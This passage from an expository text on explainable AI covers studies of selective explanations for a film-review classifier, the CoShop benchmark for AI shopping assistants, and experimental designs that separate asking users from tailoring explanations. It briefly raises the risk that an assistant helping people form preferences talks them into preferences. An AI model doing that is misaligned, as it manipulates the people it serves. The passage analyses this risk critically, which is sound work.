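Lai and colleagues infer that the selective explanations improved perceived understanding and that the chance to give input made the system seem more useful. They attribute the possible time saving to practice, since people who gave input had already worked through ten reviews.

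This is a reasonable interpretation, but the studies do not establish it. Participants in the first study gave input and also received explanations based on their own answers, so individual tailoring could have made the system seem more useful. The researchers had no group that gave input and then saw the original explanations. The effect may also have been about the same size in both studies despite being significant in only one, since a moderate difference can easily miss significance with roughly 40 people in each group.

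The second study shows that selective explanations can help people without asking them for input. Each participant saw a random set of reviews, half of which the classifier had labelled wrongly. Selective explanations reduced acceptance of the wrong labels from 44.4 to 31.5 per cent and raised overall accuracy from 74.6 to 81.8 per cent. These figures imply that acceptance of correct labels rose slightly, from 93.6 to 95.1 per cent, so participants did not simply become more suspicious.

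Greying out words seems to have helped because it raised the share of highlighted words that supported the correct label when the classifier was wrong, from 35.9 per cent in the original explanations to 43.5 per cent in the selective ones. With "this" and "to" no longer emphasised, the remaining highlights are informative about the review even when the classifier has misjudged it. Part of the benefit therefore comes from the judgement of the people who chose the words, and, as Lai and colleagues point out, it might not carry over to a task those people know little about.

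In both studies, there was no such improvement when everyone judged the same 20 reviews. In the first study, mistakes were concentrated in two of those reviews, so the accuracy results depended heavily on which reviews were selected.

### Helping people form a preference

If people construct preferences anyway, designers could help them do it well instead of trying not to influence them. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) make this argument about shopping assistants in *Beyond expert users*. Someone who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread on a hiking boot, cannot say which depth they want, so an assistant that only asks questions will get either no answer or one that means little.

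The researchers divide product features into three groups. People can state a preference about search features, such as price, as soon as someone asks. They need to see examples to judge experience features, and they need a technical explanation to judge credence features. For a loan explanation, length might be a search feature and tone an experience feature. The person the lender compares Ana with would be a credence feature, because she first has to learn that this choice can change which reason appears most important.

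Saracay and colleagues tested the idea with 25 people who imagined buying a sweater. For each of ten features, participants could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for a technical explanation. Every participant asked for help with at least one feature, and 44 per cent used both kinds of help. Participants went on to state a preference in 85 per cent of cases after seeing examples and in 75 per cent after an explanation. Gender was the only feature that fell into the same group for everyone, so a designer cannot decide in advance which questions an individual will be able to answer.

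However, the researchers counted any written preference as a success, and people who have asked for help may feel obliged to write something. The study did not test whether they would give the same answer a week later or be happier with the sweater, and it had no group that simply answered the same question twice.

The paper's benchmark, CoShop, tests AI shopping assistants with simulated customers who start with few preferences. After up to five turns of conversation, the assistant recommends five products and the customer chooses one. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the assistant, customers chose the right product 94.3 per cent of the time when it received all their preferences in advance, but only 27.6 per cent when it had to help them develop those preferences. None of the five models tested exceeded 56 per cent in any product category, though newer models may do better.

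CoShop cannot measure whether an assistant talks people into preferences, which is the main danger of this approach. Each simulated customer has a hidden target product that determines every preference from the start, so a suitable example or explanation makes the customer aware of the right preference and never creates a wrong one. Real people have no such target, which leaves them open to persuasion. The simulated customers also never change their minds or forget, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic.

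A lender that teaches Ana about explanations could choose examples that make short, reassuring messages look best, because such messages lead to fewer complaints. Including practice cases with known errors would help guard against this, since she could see which explanations help her find the errors. She would then form her preference partly from evidence of what works. This takes time, so it makes more sense for a loan officer who will read thousands of explanations than for an applicant who will read one.

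### Separating asking from tailoring

An experiment with four groups can measure the effects of asking and tailoring separately. Suppose 400 people use a classifier to judge film reviews. Half of them first answer questions about the explanations they want. Within each half, researchers randomly assign people to standard or tailored explanations. They count how often people in each group accept a wrong label. The table shows three sets of invented results.

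| | Not asked, standard | Not asked, tailored | Asked, standard | Asked, tailored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result A | 44% | 40% | 34% | 30% |
| Result B | 44% | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| Result C | 44% | 34% | 54% | 44% |

In Result A, acceptance of wrong labels falls by 14 points between the first and last groups, from 44 to 30 per cent. Asking people accounts for 10 of those points. Tailoring accounts for the other 4, and its effect is the same whether or not people were asked. Many studies would include only these two groups and credit tailoring with the whole drop. The designer could get most of the benefit by asking people a few questions and showing everyone the same explanation.

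Result B has the same 14-point difference but a different cause. Asking and tailoring each reduce acceptance by 4 points alone, which would add up to 8 if the effects were independent. The remaining 6 points are an interaction:

interaction = (asked, tailored − asked, standard) − (not asked, tailored − not asked, standard)

= (30 − 40) − (40 − 44) = −6

Tailoring works better here for people who have been asked for their preferences, perhaps because they know what to look for. A designer would need to both ask users and tailor the explanations.

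In Result C, tailoring reduces acceptance of wrong labels by 10 points, but asking raises it by 10, perhaps because people trust a system more once it has consulted them. A study with only the first and last groups would therefore find no effect. The designer should then keep the tailoring but find a way to do it without asking.

Interactions are harder to detect than the separate effects. Suppose individual acceptance rates have a standard deviation of 20 points. With 100 people in each group, the standard error is 2 points for the average effect of tailoring and 4 points for the interaction. The 6-point interaction in Result B would be only 1.5 standard errors from zero, so the study would probably miss it. With 400 people in each group, it would be 3 standard errors from zero.

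### Tailoring without asking

Lai and colleagues used other people's answers to tailor explanations for the group that was not asked. This worked because most people agree that "masterpiece" is more informative about a film than "this". It would work less well for recourse advice, since people with identical credit records can differ in what they are able to change.

Researchers could also tailor explanations to a person's past behaviour. If a loan officer has opened the counterfactual in 45 of the last 50 cases, the software can show it first without asking. This requires records from before the experiment, and clicks can be ambiguous.

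The researchers should use the same source of preferences for both tailored groups. If people who were asked received explanations based on their own answers and the others received explanations based on a panel, the groups would differ in the quality of tailoring as well as in whether they were asked. The researchers can instead ask half the participants, set their answers aside, and use the panel's preferences for both tailored groups. A fifth group could receive explanations based on their own answers. If people accepted 30 per cent of wrong labels with the panel's preferences and 27 per cent with their own, using individual answers would have reduced acceptance by 3 percentage points.

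If the researchers set answers aside, people who believe their answers will shape the explanations may be annoyed when nothing changes, and misleading them would be hard to justify. The researchers could truthfully say that the answers are for research. To measure the effect of having control, they could tell the fifth group that its answers will determine what it sees.

The groups also need equal practice. Participants who are not asked about their preferences should read the same ten reviews and perhaps answer neutral questions about them, such as whether the film is a comedy. Otherwise, any advantage for the group that was asked could come from having read more reviews.

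### Changing the order and asking again

Randomising the order of questions can show whether one answer affects the next. Researchers could give half the participants the multiple-choice list first and the text box second, and reverse the order for the rest. If people ask for mechanistic explanations in the text box less often after seeing a list that omits them, the list has influenced what they write. Researchers should also vary the order of options within the list, so that no explanation benefits from always coming first.

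The same approach works for judgements. Some people could rate an explanation before they say which type they prefer, and others afterwards. If the second group rates the same explanation lower, the preference question has probably made them more critical. By asking everyone at some point, the researchers also learn what people in the "not asked" groups say they want, although the explanations those people have already seen may have influenced their answers.

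A delayed retest can help distinguish a change in what people report from a change in what they want. Suppose 40 per cent of people who start with a text box ask for a mechanistic explanation. Two weeks later, the researchers give the text box to people who originally used the list. If about 40 per cent of them ask for a mechanistic explanation, the list affected only what they reported at the time, or its influence has faded. If only 20 per cent do, the list has probably had a lasting effect on what they want. Testing some people after ten minutes and others after two weeks would show how quickly the influence fades.

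The retest should use new examples, because people may remember their earlier answers and repeat them. It should also include people who have never answered before. If 45 per cent of these newcomers want a counterfactual, compared with 60 per cent of people who were asked two weeks earlier, the first survey has shifted preferences by 15 percentage points. High agreement between each person's two answers would not reveal this shift, since everyone who changed their mind during the first survey could give the same answer again in the second.
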